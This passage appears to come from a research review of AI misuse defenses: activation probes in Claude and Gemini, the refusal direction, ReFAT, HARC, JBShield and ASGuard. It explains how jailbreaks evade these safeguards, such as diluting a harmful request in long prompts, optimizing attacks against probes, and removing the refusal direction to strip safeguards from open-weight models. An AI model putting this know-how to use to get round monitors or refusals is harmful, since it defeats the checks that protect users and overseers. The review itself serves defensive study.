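The upper limit of a 95% interval is the value of *μ* at which the chance of finding one or fewer is 2.5%. That chance is e^(−*μ*) · (1 + *μ*), which equals 0.025 when *μ* is about 5.57. The lower limit is the value at which the chance of finding one or more is 2.5%. That chance is 1 − e^(−*μ*), which equals 0.025 when *μ* is about 0.025. Dividing both limits by 198 gives a rate between 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand attempts.

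The oldest system's rate of 0.0187 per thousand attempts falls within that interval. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. If testers had found only one vulnerability in 300,000 attempts, the interval would have narrowly excluded the oldest system's rate.

The calculation is also generous, because the tests differed. Between the second and third systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions and marking schemes to practice with, and moved reward money from partial jailbreaks to universal ones. Testers who are paid less for partial jailbreaks may report fewer of them. Attempts are also not really independent, since a tester who finds one weakness can often turn it into several reports.

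The fairest comparison is between the last two systems, because Anthropic tested both under the new rules and built the second stage of both from Claude Haiku 4.5. They differ mainly in the probe, though they also protected different Claude models. If the earlier system's rate had held, testers would have expected to find 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about an even chance of finding at most one. The test therefore gives no sign that the probe made the system more or less robust, but it does show that Anthropic could cut the computation by a factor of eight without an obvious loss.

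The absence of a universal jailbreak is also weak evidence, because outside experts broke the earlier two-stage system even though testers in the reward program had found none.

### What the probe adds to a text classifier

Better evidence for the probe itself comes from an experiment with about 7,000 stored exchanges in which people had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used only exchanges from testers whose work had never gone into the training data. They compared a probe trained on Claude Sonnet 4 with the two text classifiers from the earlier cascade. For a fair comparison, they set each detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

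The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the smaller text classifier and almost as well as the larger one, which takes thousands of times more computation. Combining the probe with the larger text classifier worked much better than either alone, while combining the two text classifiers helped only a little.

The likely reason is that the probe made different mistakes. The team measured how similarly each pair of detectors ranked the exchanges from least to most suspicious. The two text classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe agreed with the larger one, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. A second detector is more likely to catch an attack that the first one misses if their mistakes have little in common.

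This test is more direct than the vulnerability counts, but it has two weaknesses. The team chose the weights for each combination on the same exchanges it used to measure success, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it should. This probably matters little, because equal weights did almost as well when combining the probe with the larger classifier. A bigger problem is that the attacks were a fixed set, and nobody had designed them to fool the probe.

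The experiment also doesn't establish why the probe has an advantage. The probe used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, while the text classifiers were built on other models. It might make different mistakes from the classifiers because it uses the internals of the model under attack, or simply because it draws on another capable model. Testing a probe on another large model that processed the same exchanges would help separate these explanations.

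### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind's probes target a different kind of misuse, requests for help with cyberattacks, which can closely resemble legitimate security questions. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained the probes on activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). These probes classify only the user's input, while Anthropic's also check the model's answer.

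The Gemini probes were trained on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. But Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and an attacker can place a harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. The simplest probe, which averages its scores over the whole prompt, missed 99.13% of such attacks.

The probe fails because it averages the scores of all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose that each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request scores 10 and every other token scores −1. With 20 other tokens in the prompt, the average is 4.5 and the probe flags it. With 900,000, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses the request. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in their averaging probe.

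An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, which should help, but ordinary tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones in a long prompt. If each of the 20 harmful tokens in the same example had a thousand times the weight of an ordinary token, the ordinary tokens would still outweigh them by 45 to 1. The attention probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 87.88% of the long attacks.

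Another solution is to use only the highest score anywhere in the prompt, which no amount of harmless text can dilute. But a longer prompt gives the probe more chances to produce a high score by accident. One such design caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Anthropic's 2025 method, which uses the peak of a running average of the scores, missed only 1.73% of the long attacks when Kramár and colleagues tested it, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

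The design they selected takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one. In the example, a stretch inside the harmful request averages 10 however long the prompt is, and a single stray token has less effect. The table compares this design with the two simpler probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which received the prompt as text and instructions to decide whether it was an attack.

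| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% |

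These results may understate how well a linear probe can work. In a separate test on other tasks, linear probes from the same training setup did much worse than an earlier team's, which Kramár and colleagues blame on settings they had tuned for larger probes. Anthropic's linear probe uses every layer, so it might also work better on long prompts, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cut their stored exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so their results don't settle whether it does.

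The last two rows of the table compare two ways of using Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect attacks. Asking the model whether a prompt was an attack gave a weighted error rate of 2.04%, slightly better than the 2.64% from applying the selected probe to its activations. This measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The main benefit of using internals in this comparison was price, since the probe cost over 10,000 times less.

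Training on long prompts could also have fixed the long-context failure. An attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained this way missed only 1.34% of the long attacks, but the training cost 22 times as much. The new design came close to that result after training only on short examples.

Google DeepMind also combined its probe with a language model. The system accepts prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and leaves the rest, which can be fewer than 10% of prompts, for Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide. One such combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly research review, noted how similar the two companies' designs were despite being developed independently.

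Google has since put probes for cyber misuse into public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed this work. But the error rates they report come from test sets, not live use. Anthropic introduced its own probes for cyber misuse with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In announcing them, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues wrote that the company might start blocking malicious traffic in real time, and that this would hinder some legitimate research.

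### Attacks aimed at the probe

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than text filters. An attacker can find wording that tricks a model into giving a harmful answer, but Anthropic expects manipulating the model's internal representations to be much harder. The company compares the probe's signal to Claude's "gut intuitions".

Anthropic's own researchers had been more cautious in 2025, when Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might be less robust than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. A prompt that changes how the model processes a request also changes the activations the probe depends on. They also warned that an attacker might have to fool only the weak first stage of a cascade. Neither of Anthropic's papers tests a probe alone against people trying to evade it, so the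 company's claim about robustness remains plausible but unproven.

A small experiment on prompt injection supports the cautious view. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) compared a probe on one layer of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with a ready-made text classifier. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless inputs, the probe caught every ordinary injection and the text classifier caught 62.5%. When an attacker with full access to the model optimized the injections to evade the probe, the probe caught 47.5% of them and the text classifier still caught 60%.

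This result shows that an attack on a probe can fail against a text classifier, which is a reason to use both, as Anthropic does. An attacker could try to fool both at once, but that should be harder than fooling one. The result doesn't show that text classifiers are harder to fool than probes, because nobody aimed an attack at the text classifier. This attacker could also see the model's activations and weights, which users of Claude and Gemini cannot.

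Secrecy offers limited protection, however. The automated attack in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* evaded Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier without access to any weights, though that result does not show how the probe performed on its own.

The Gemini results are discouraging too. Kramár and colleagues had another model rewrite harmful requests to disguise them, and counted only the rewritten requests that still led to a harmful answer. The selected probe missed 42.46% of these, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed 20.65%. The test was mild because the attacking model got only one try at each request and no feedback. The team says its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

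### Using activations without explaining them

Neither company needed to know what the activations mean. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave their probe activations from every layer because this let through the fewest attacks, without having to find out which layers represent harm or how. In the stored-exchange experiment, they used a text classifier's judgments as labels, and labels from the original data worked about as well.

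Google DeepMind automated part of the probe design with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the best versions. It tried about 2,500 kinds of probe. It rediscovered the idea of taking the highest score, and its best design performed about as well as the one the researchers had selected. Some of the later programs contained comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", which the researchers found hard to understand.

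Anthropic says that its probes build on its interpretability research, and researchers originally used probes to study what information a network contains. But the finished defense uses only a tool from that research, not an explanation of how Claude produces a harmful answer. Methods designed to be easier to interpret have not clearly worked better as detectors. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that researchers in earlier studies had trouble using sparse features to outperform plain probes, though the features helped them find misleading patterns in training data.

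Probes can also rely on misleading patterns. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, though all of them flagged the same share of ordinary conversations. The probe may be responding partly to technical chemistry and biology, which usually accompany a request for a weapon but also appear in a student's homework. Its accuracy on stored attacks cannot show whether this is happening, because those attacks contain both the subject matter and the harmful purpose.

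## The refusal direction: from a finding about internals to a defense

The probes in Claude and Gemini use activations that nobody has interpreted. Researchers know more about the refusal direction, because they have directly tested its effect on refusals. Several groups have since built defenses around it, and their results are some of the best evidence on whether a causal finding about a model's internals helps protect the model.

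### Finding the direction and testing it

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave chat models a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones. For each prompt *x*, they recorded the activations *h*(*x*) at one layer and one token near the end of the prompt. They then subtracted one average from the other:

*r* = (average of *h*(*x*) over harmful prompts) − (average of *h*(*x*) over harmless prompts).

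This calculation, called the difference in means, needs no training, and studies as recent as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still use it.

To check that the direction affects refusals and doesn't merely reflect the subjects of the prompts, Arditi and colleagues removed it and added it. For removal, they scaled *r* to length 1, giving *r̂* = *r* / |*r*|, and replaced the activations at every layer and token with

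*h*′ = *h* − (*r̂* · *h*) *r̂*.

For addition, they replaced *h* with *h* + *r* at a single layer.

Suppose a layer had only two activations. Two harmful prompts give (4, 5) and (6, 7), which average (5, 6), and two harmless prompts give (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The difference between the averages is *r* = (3, 4), which has length 5, so *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8). If a new harmful prompt gives (4, 7), its component along *r̂* is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8. Removing that component leaves (4, 7) − 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to *r*. Adding *r* to the harmless prompt's (1, 3) gives (4, 7), the same activations as the new harmful prompt.

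Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights. In each one, removing the refusal direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The same knowledge helps people strip the safeguards from open-weight models. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, call the resulting models "abliterated".

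The removal and addition tests don't explain how the model computes the direction from a prompt, or what the direction represents.

### Several directions, and a separate signal for harmfulness

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that the original direction is not the only one that controls refusal. They used gradients to search for directions that pass both tests and leave answers to harmless prompts unchanged. The directions they found had fewer side effects. Removing the difference-in-means direction from Gemma 2 9B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing the new direction lowered it only to 56.7.

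They also found sets of perpendicular directions *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ for which any combination

*λ*₁*b*₁ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ, with no *λ* below zero,

controls refusal. Every model they tested had such sets with up to five directions. However, perpendicular directions don't necessarily belong to separate mechanisms, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular directions, the other also became weaker further on in the model.

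Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that don't affect one another in this way at any layer, and found several. Each was less effective than the original, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the original. This suggests that refusal has several partly independent causes. Because they aimed every search at the same target responses, they may have missed others.

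In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, typical pairs of directions had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, so they were related but clearly different. Yet adding any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for more details.

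Removing a direction separated the kinds of refusal better. Without the safety direction, the models nearly stopped refusing on safety grounds but still turned down roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond their abilities. Jailbreaks target safety refusals, so these results don't change much of the original finding for defenders. The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found are a bigger problem because they all affect refusals of harmful requests.

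Another revision concerns what the direction represents. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting. Activations at the end of the prompt clustered by whether the model would refuse, while those at the end of the instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful one. The difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions at this earlier token gives a harmfulness direction.

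Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test to tell them apart. In a LessWrong post of the same title, they describe following a harmless instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, and telling the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

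A reader objected that answering "No" is not a refusal, which casts doubt on whether the refusal direction produces real refusals. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that the direction's effect may be shallow, and that it may simply make the model produce the words it learned to use when refusing.

They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place. A detector that reads the harmfulness signal could catch these jailbreaks. On Qwen2, their detector reached 75% accuracy on jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a text filter.

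### Refusal feature adversarial training

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, used the refusal direction to change how a model learns to refuse. They first tested whether different jailbreaks have a common effect inside the model. They collected successful jailbreaks from four kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and measured how each attack shifted the model's activations relative to the original request. All four shifted the activations partly away from refusal, far more than chance would explain.

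They then ran the same jailbreaks while holding the component along the refusal direction at its average for the original, undisguised requests. This sharply reduced the success of all four attacks. It shows that the direction can stop these jailbreaks, but it is weaker evidence that the jailbreaks work by suppressing the direction, because adding the direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests. The measured shifts provide some further evidence that they do.

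Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the direction is close to the worst thing an attacker could do to the activations. They compared it with 99 random changes of the same size, and removing directions taken from the last few layers did more damage than nearly all of the random changes. This is a weak test, because a random change among thousands of activations is unlikely to affect refusals much, while a deliberate search might find something worse than removing the direction.

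The training method, ReFAT, follows from this analysis. ReFAT skips the search that latent adversarial training requires and removes the refusal direction instead. For a harmful request *x* with a refusal *y* as the correct answer, the loss is

−*p* · log *P*(*y* | *x*, direction removed) − (1 − *p*) · log *P*(*y* | *x*),

where *p* is the share of cases in which the program removes the direction. A second term trains the model to keep answering harmless requests. Since training changes the activations, the program recalculates the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. Once training is over, the model runs normally, with nothing removed.

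Suppose *p* is 0.5 and a model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 normally but only 0.1 without the direction. The loss is 0.5 × 2.30 + 0.5 × 0.11, or about 1.2, nearly all of it from the case without the direction. If training raises the 0.1 to 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.16. To refuse that reliably without the direction, the model has to use other signs that the request is harmful.

The table shows the four attacks' average success rate against each model, calculated from Yu and colleagues' results. The last column shows how many times the program runs the model forward to compute an answer and backward to compute gradients, relative to ordinary refusal training.

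| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 16.6% | 70.9% | 34.8% | none |
| Refusal training on the same data | 16.5% | 41.6% | 26.5% | 1 / 1 |
| Attacks written as text (R2D2) | 12.4% | 27.2% | not tested | 2,566 / 6 |
| Attacks on the embeddings | 9.2% | 27.0% | 12.0% | 11 / 11 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.0% | not tested | not tested | 11 / 11 |
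| ReFAT | 7.8% | 18.4% | 9.2% | 1.5 / 1 |

ReFAT had the lowest average attack success rate on every model, though not the lowest rate for every attack. It needed about a ninth as many passes as the embedding and latent methods, and about a thousandth as many as R2D2. General ability hardly changed. On Llama 3, the score on a broad knowledge test fell from 65.9% to 65.2%.

### Did the gain come from understanding?

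The comparison between ReFAT and ordinary refusal training is close to the experiment needed to show that understanding helps. For each model, both methods used the same data and similar amounts of computation. They also led to almost the same rate of false refusals on harmless requests that sound risky. Llama 3 answered 97.6% of these after ReFAT and 96.4% after ordinary training, and the other two models differed by less than half a percentage point. The only deliberate difference was that ReFAT removed the refusal direction, and this more than halved the average attack success rate on all three models.

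This isolates the benefit of removing the direction but not of knowing which direction to remove, because training against any damaging change to a model's internals might help. Training against attacks on the embeddings, which a program finds without anyone interpreting them, gave about five-sixths of ReFAT's improvement over refusal training on Llama 3 and Gemma, and a little under two-thirds on Mistral. On Llama 3 and Gemma, knowing the refusal direction mostly saved developers from having to search for attacks. A sharper test would train one copy of the model while removing the refusal direction and another while making an equally large change in a random direction. Yu and colleagues' main comparison has no such control.

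The tests also used weaker attacks than a determined attacker would. Some searched for weaknesses in the trained model, but none was designed specifically to defeat ReFAT. When Yu and colleagues removed the refusal direction directly, Llama 3 trained with ReFAT gave harmful answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 50.8% after ordinary refusal training. But ReFAT trains against that same change, and an attacker could look for one of the independent directions instead.

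Some of the remaining failures came when Llama 3 answered in other languages or in slang. The researchers had calculated the direction from ordinary English instructions, and they recommend using more varied instructions.

### Linking harmfulness to refusal

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, built a defense on the later finding that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that jailbreaks that assigned the model a persona suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction active. Jailbreaks that reworded the request did the reverse, and those that hid the request in code suppressed both directions.

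This doesn't fit easily with Yu and colleagues' claim that jailbreaks share one mechanism. Part of the disagreement may come from where each team measured. Yu and colleagues took their "refusal feature" from the last token of the user's turn, which may be close to where Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness signal.

Chua and colleagues also measured activations while the model wrote its answer. With persona and rewording jailbreaks, both signals became strong again then, but too late to stop the answer. The signals were weaker when the request was hidden in code. Bullwinkel and colleagues had found that a classifier inside the model could label harmful answers in long conversations as harmless, so this late signal may not appear with every kind of jailbreak.

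HARC trains a model to activate the two directions together. Let *p*_harm and *p*_ref be the cosines between the model's activations and each direction. For a harmful prompt, part of the loss is

max(0, *m* − *p*_harm) + max(0, *m* − *p*_ref),

where *m* is a fixed target. If *m* were 0.5 and a jailbreak gave *p*_harm = 0.6 and *p*_ref = 0.1, the loss would be 0 + 0.4, and training would push up the refusal signal alone. For harmless prompts, the loss pushes both cosines down to zero or below. HARC applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the answer, so that a model which misses the danger in the prompt has another chance to refuse.

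| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: attack success | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless requests refused | Qwen 2.5 7B: attack success | Qwen 2.5 7B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Refusal training on the same data | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

The attack figures are averages over four kinds of jailbreak. HARC resisted attacks better and refused fewer harmless requests than refusal training on the same data, which is unusual because stronger defenses tend to refuse more harmless requests. But HARC also has a term that keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones, and the refusal training did not. That term could explain much of the difference in false refusals, so this comparison shows less clearly than ReFAT's how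 much the finding itself helps.

The analysis did help explain where HARC would fail. The method strengthens signals that are already present, so it can do little about a jailbreak that suppresses both signals. On Llama 3.1 8B, requests hidden in code still succeeded 29.0% of the time, down from 35.0%, while the other three kinds of jailbreak succeeded 6% of the time or less. On Llama 3.1 70B, the success rates of those three fell below 1%, and that of the code jailbreaks fell from 68.8% to 24.2%. A developer who knows this can look for a separate remedy. Chua and colleagues suggest including disguised requests when calculating the directions.

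The HARC paper did not test the defense against attackers who knew how it worked, and it says such tests are needed before anyone makes strong claims about HARC. It also found that a person with access to the weights could undo the defense by training the model on about 160 harmful examples.

### A detector broken and rebuilt

Detectors based on internal directions have been tested against adaptive attacks that ReFAT and HARC have not. *JBShield* (2025) describes a detector that reads two concepts from a model's activations. The "toxic" concept separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak" concept separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. The detector flags a prompt only if its scores for both concepts pass their thresholds. A plain harmful request lacks the jailbreak concept, so the detector lets it through, but the model should refuse it anyway.

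JBShield's developers tested adaptive attacks with 50 jailbreak prompts for each model. On Llama 3 8B, they reported a 0% success rate for a standard automated attack they had modified to target both concepts.

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Kemal Derya and Berk Sunar noted that the paper gave few details of that modified attack, and designed their own. Their attacker had full access to Llama 3 8B and to the detector. In the main tests, the attack produced a candidate prompt for 88 of 100 requests. Its success rate on those 88 reached 53.4%, which means it got forbidden answers to about 47 requests. Recalibrating JBShield with different numbers of examples left the rate between 43.6% and 64.1%. JBShield can also adjust the model's activations to push it toward refusing, which lowered the rate in the main test to 30.7%.

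JBShield flagged a prompt only if it triggered both the jailbreak concept and the toxic concept, which was an obvious weakness in hindsight. All of the successful prompts still triggered the jailbreak concept, but almost none triggered the toxic one. JBShield also read each concept at only one layer, so it could not detect what happened elsewhere in the model.

Derya and Sunar's replacement measures the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens of the prompt. This gives 15 cosines, *f*₁ to *f*₁₅. The detector compares them with the averages for harmless prompts and for plain harmful ones, and flags a prompt that is unlike both groups. If the 15 numbers varied independently, its distance from a group would be

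√( Σ ((*f*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *s*ᵢ)² ), summed over *i* = 1, …, 15,

where *μ*ᵢ is the group's average for that number and *s*ᵢ its usual variation. A cosine that normally averages 0.20 and varies by 0.02 would add 25 to the sum if it came out at 0.30. The full formula, called the Mahalanobis distance, also allows for numbers that tend to rise and fall together. The typical distance was 2.7 for ordinary prompts and 7.1 for the prompts that had beaten JBShield, and the new detector caught all 164 of those.

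Derya and Sunar then attacked their own detector, again with full knowledge of how it worked. The better of two new attacks succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. With so few requests, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. Most attempts used nearly all of the 600 steps allowed. Allowing more steps might not have helped much, because the successful attempts took only 181 on average.

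Derya and Sunar attribute this resistance to a conflict between the attacker's goals. To jailbreak the model, the attacker has to suppress the refusal direction, and they argue that this makes the prompt look less like a harmless one. This argument is doubtful because harmful prompts, by definition, have more of the refusal direction than harmless ones, so suppressing it should make a prompt look more harmless. Their measurements support another explanation they give, that an attacker who controls the activations at one layer cannot easily control what later layers do with them.

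The detector has practical limits too. Derya and Sunar tested it only on Llama 3 8B, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, a hundred times the share that Anthropic's system with a probe flagged in real traffic. At the 5% threshold, it caught all the prompts that had beaten JBShield, but with a threshold that flagged 1%, it caught 81%. It was also worse than JBShield at catching some older attacks. It caught 58% of the jailbreaks from one method that writes fluent, natural prompts, compared with 77% for JBShield. JBShield had an advantage in that test because it had seen examples of each kind of attack, while the new detector had seen none.

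Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, found a similar pattern with other detectors. One compares a prompt's activations with a fixed refusal vector. When they attacked it with full knowledge of its design, it caught almost nothing, and 90% of attempts on the Vicuna 7B model both evaded it and produced a harmful answer. Their own detector records which harmless examples a prompt's activations most resemble at each layer. It still caught 85% of the attacks they aimed at it on the same model.

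Like Derya and Sunar's detector, this one checks many layers, but it doesn't use the refusal direction. The improvement over JBShield may therefore come more from checking several places in the model than from knowing what the direction does. The two studies used different models and attacks, so their results can't show whether this is true. Derya and Sunar could test it by rerunning their detector with random directions at the same layers and tokens.

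## Circuits and sparse features: repairs aimed at an explained weakness

A developer can use the refusal direction without knowing how the model computes it from a prompt. Researchers who study circuits try to trace that computation. If they can learn why a particular jailbreak works, a developer might be able to fix the cause without changing the rest of the model.

A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out a step of computation. In a language model, these components are mainly attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the behavior continues, or by switching off the circuit and checking whether the behavior stops.

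Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them take part in several unrelated tasks. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations *h* as a much longer list of features *z*, nearly all of them zero for any given token, and then tries to rebuild the activations from those features:

*z* = σ(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc), *ĥ* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec.

Training sets the weights *W* and constants *b* so that *ĥ* is close to *h*, while σ keeps most features at zero. Suppose *h* is (3.1, 4), *b*_dec is zero, and the only active feature has strength 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). Then *ĥ* is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0). Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. They can't name the error, though the model may use information in it.

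### A jailbreak traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how a jailbreak partly worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model at the time. The prompt asked the model to join the first letters of several words, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make one. Claude wrote the word, gave one sentence of information and then refused to continue. When asked directly, it refused at once.

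A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method. Researchers build an approximate copy of the model in which features (30 million in this case) replace the MLPs. They then draw a graph of how the active features affect one another on a single prompt. With the direct question, features for "bomb" and "make" activated features for making a bomb, which in turn activated features for harmful requests, and those led to the refusal.

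With the jailbreak, separate parts of the model each contributed letters to the output, and the model wrote the word "bomb" without first combining them into the idea of one. Even after writing the word, it did not connect it with the instruction to make a bomb. The features for making a bomb became active only when Claude's own answer contained that phrase.

Because the graph describes a copy, Lindsey and colleagues checked the explanation on Claude itself. Activating a feature for making a bomb just after Claude had written "bomb", at ten times the strength it reached later, could make Claude refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general raised the chance of a refusal from almost nothing to only 6%. This supports the explanation that Claude had not connected the bomb with the request to make one. But a tenfold activation is far from normal, so the test shows that the feature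 can trigger a refusal without showing that its absence was the only cause.

The explanation of why Claude stopped after one sentence was less complete. Features that mark a new sentence seemed to help start the refusal, and a prompt that discouraged Claude from ending its sentence made the jailbreak somewhat more effective. But when the researchers switched those features off, Claude mostly refused directly if they held attention fixed and kept complying if they let it change. An important part of the mechanism therefore involved attention, which the method does not trace. The method also couldn't show why the refusal features had stayed inactive earlier.

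Lindsey and colleagues did not turn this account into a defense. The account suggests training the model to reconsider a request after decoding it, but an output filter could have caught this answer without the account, because the dangerous phrase appeared in plain English. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They warn that failing to find a problem with the method would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe.

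The same method later exposed an unexpected false refusal. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey described a failed jailbreak that spelled "bomb" with spaces between the letters. They had expected Claude to refuse it for the same reason as the direct question, but the graph showed almost no influence from the word "make". This implied that Claude would also refuse a harmless question about how to detect a bomb if "bomb" was spelled with spaces, and it did.

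A developer could use that finding to reduce false refusals. But when Chen and Lindsey traced the refusal back, they mostly reached errors, the part of the model's activity that the features don't capture, so they could not explain why Claude refused. They suspect that jailbreaks in Claude's training data taught it to refuse spaced-out words, but they found no direct evidence for this.

### ASGuard: finding, scaling and retraining

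In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) used a circuit to build and test a repair for a known gap in refusal training. Many models refuse a harmful request phrased in the present tense but answer it when it is rephrased in the past tense, as if it were a question about history.

They made 20 versions of each of 100 harmful requests. They then compared requests that a model refused only in the present tense with requests that it refused in both tenses. For each pair of prompts, a program estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to the change in the answer. A connection from component *u* to component *v* gets the score

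(*z* − *z*′) · *g*,

where *z* and *z*′ are *u*'s outputs for the past-tense and present-tense prompts, and *g* is the average effect that a small change in *v*'s input has on a measure of the model's answer. If *u*'s output differs by 2 and *g* is 0.3, the score is 0.6. The program kept the 5,000 connections with the highest scores. Park and colleagues then picked out the attention heads that appeared in the circuits for successful jailbreaks but not in those for failed ones.

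To check that these heads mattered, the researchers set their outputs to zero. The attack success rate fell by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 points when they did the same to random heads. The heads contribute to the weakness, but most of it remained without them. Park and colleagues think the heads detect the past tense and signal that the request is a historical question. The evidence for this is modest, since a probe on the best head in Llama 3.1 8B told the tenses apart only 77% of the time, and guessing would get about half right.

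The developers next learned a scaling factor for each number these heads output. If a head outputs (2, −1, 4) and its factors are (0.5, 1, 0.1), the scaled output is (1, −1, 0.4). They trained only the factors, to make the model more likely to refuse past-tense requests. They then held the factors fixed while fine-tuning the model's weights on examples of refusals. Finally, they removed the factors, so the repaired model takes no more compute to run than the original.

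Park and colleagues argue that the model learns to refuse without relying on the vulnerable heads, and still does so once the factors are removed. This explanation is uncertain. The factors make refusing easier during fine-tuning, whereas refusal feature adversarial training helps by making refusing harder.

The table compares ASGuard with ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of 30% refusals of past-tense requests and 70% normal conversation. The harmless requests come from a difficult part of OR-Bench.

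| Model | Training | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No further training | 42% | 28.9% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 3% | 80.3% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ASGuard | 8% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No further training | 51% | 12.9% | 74.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 98.5% | 74.1% |
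| Qwen 2.5 7B | ASGuard | 8% | 70.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | No further training | 38% | 70.5% | 72.2% |
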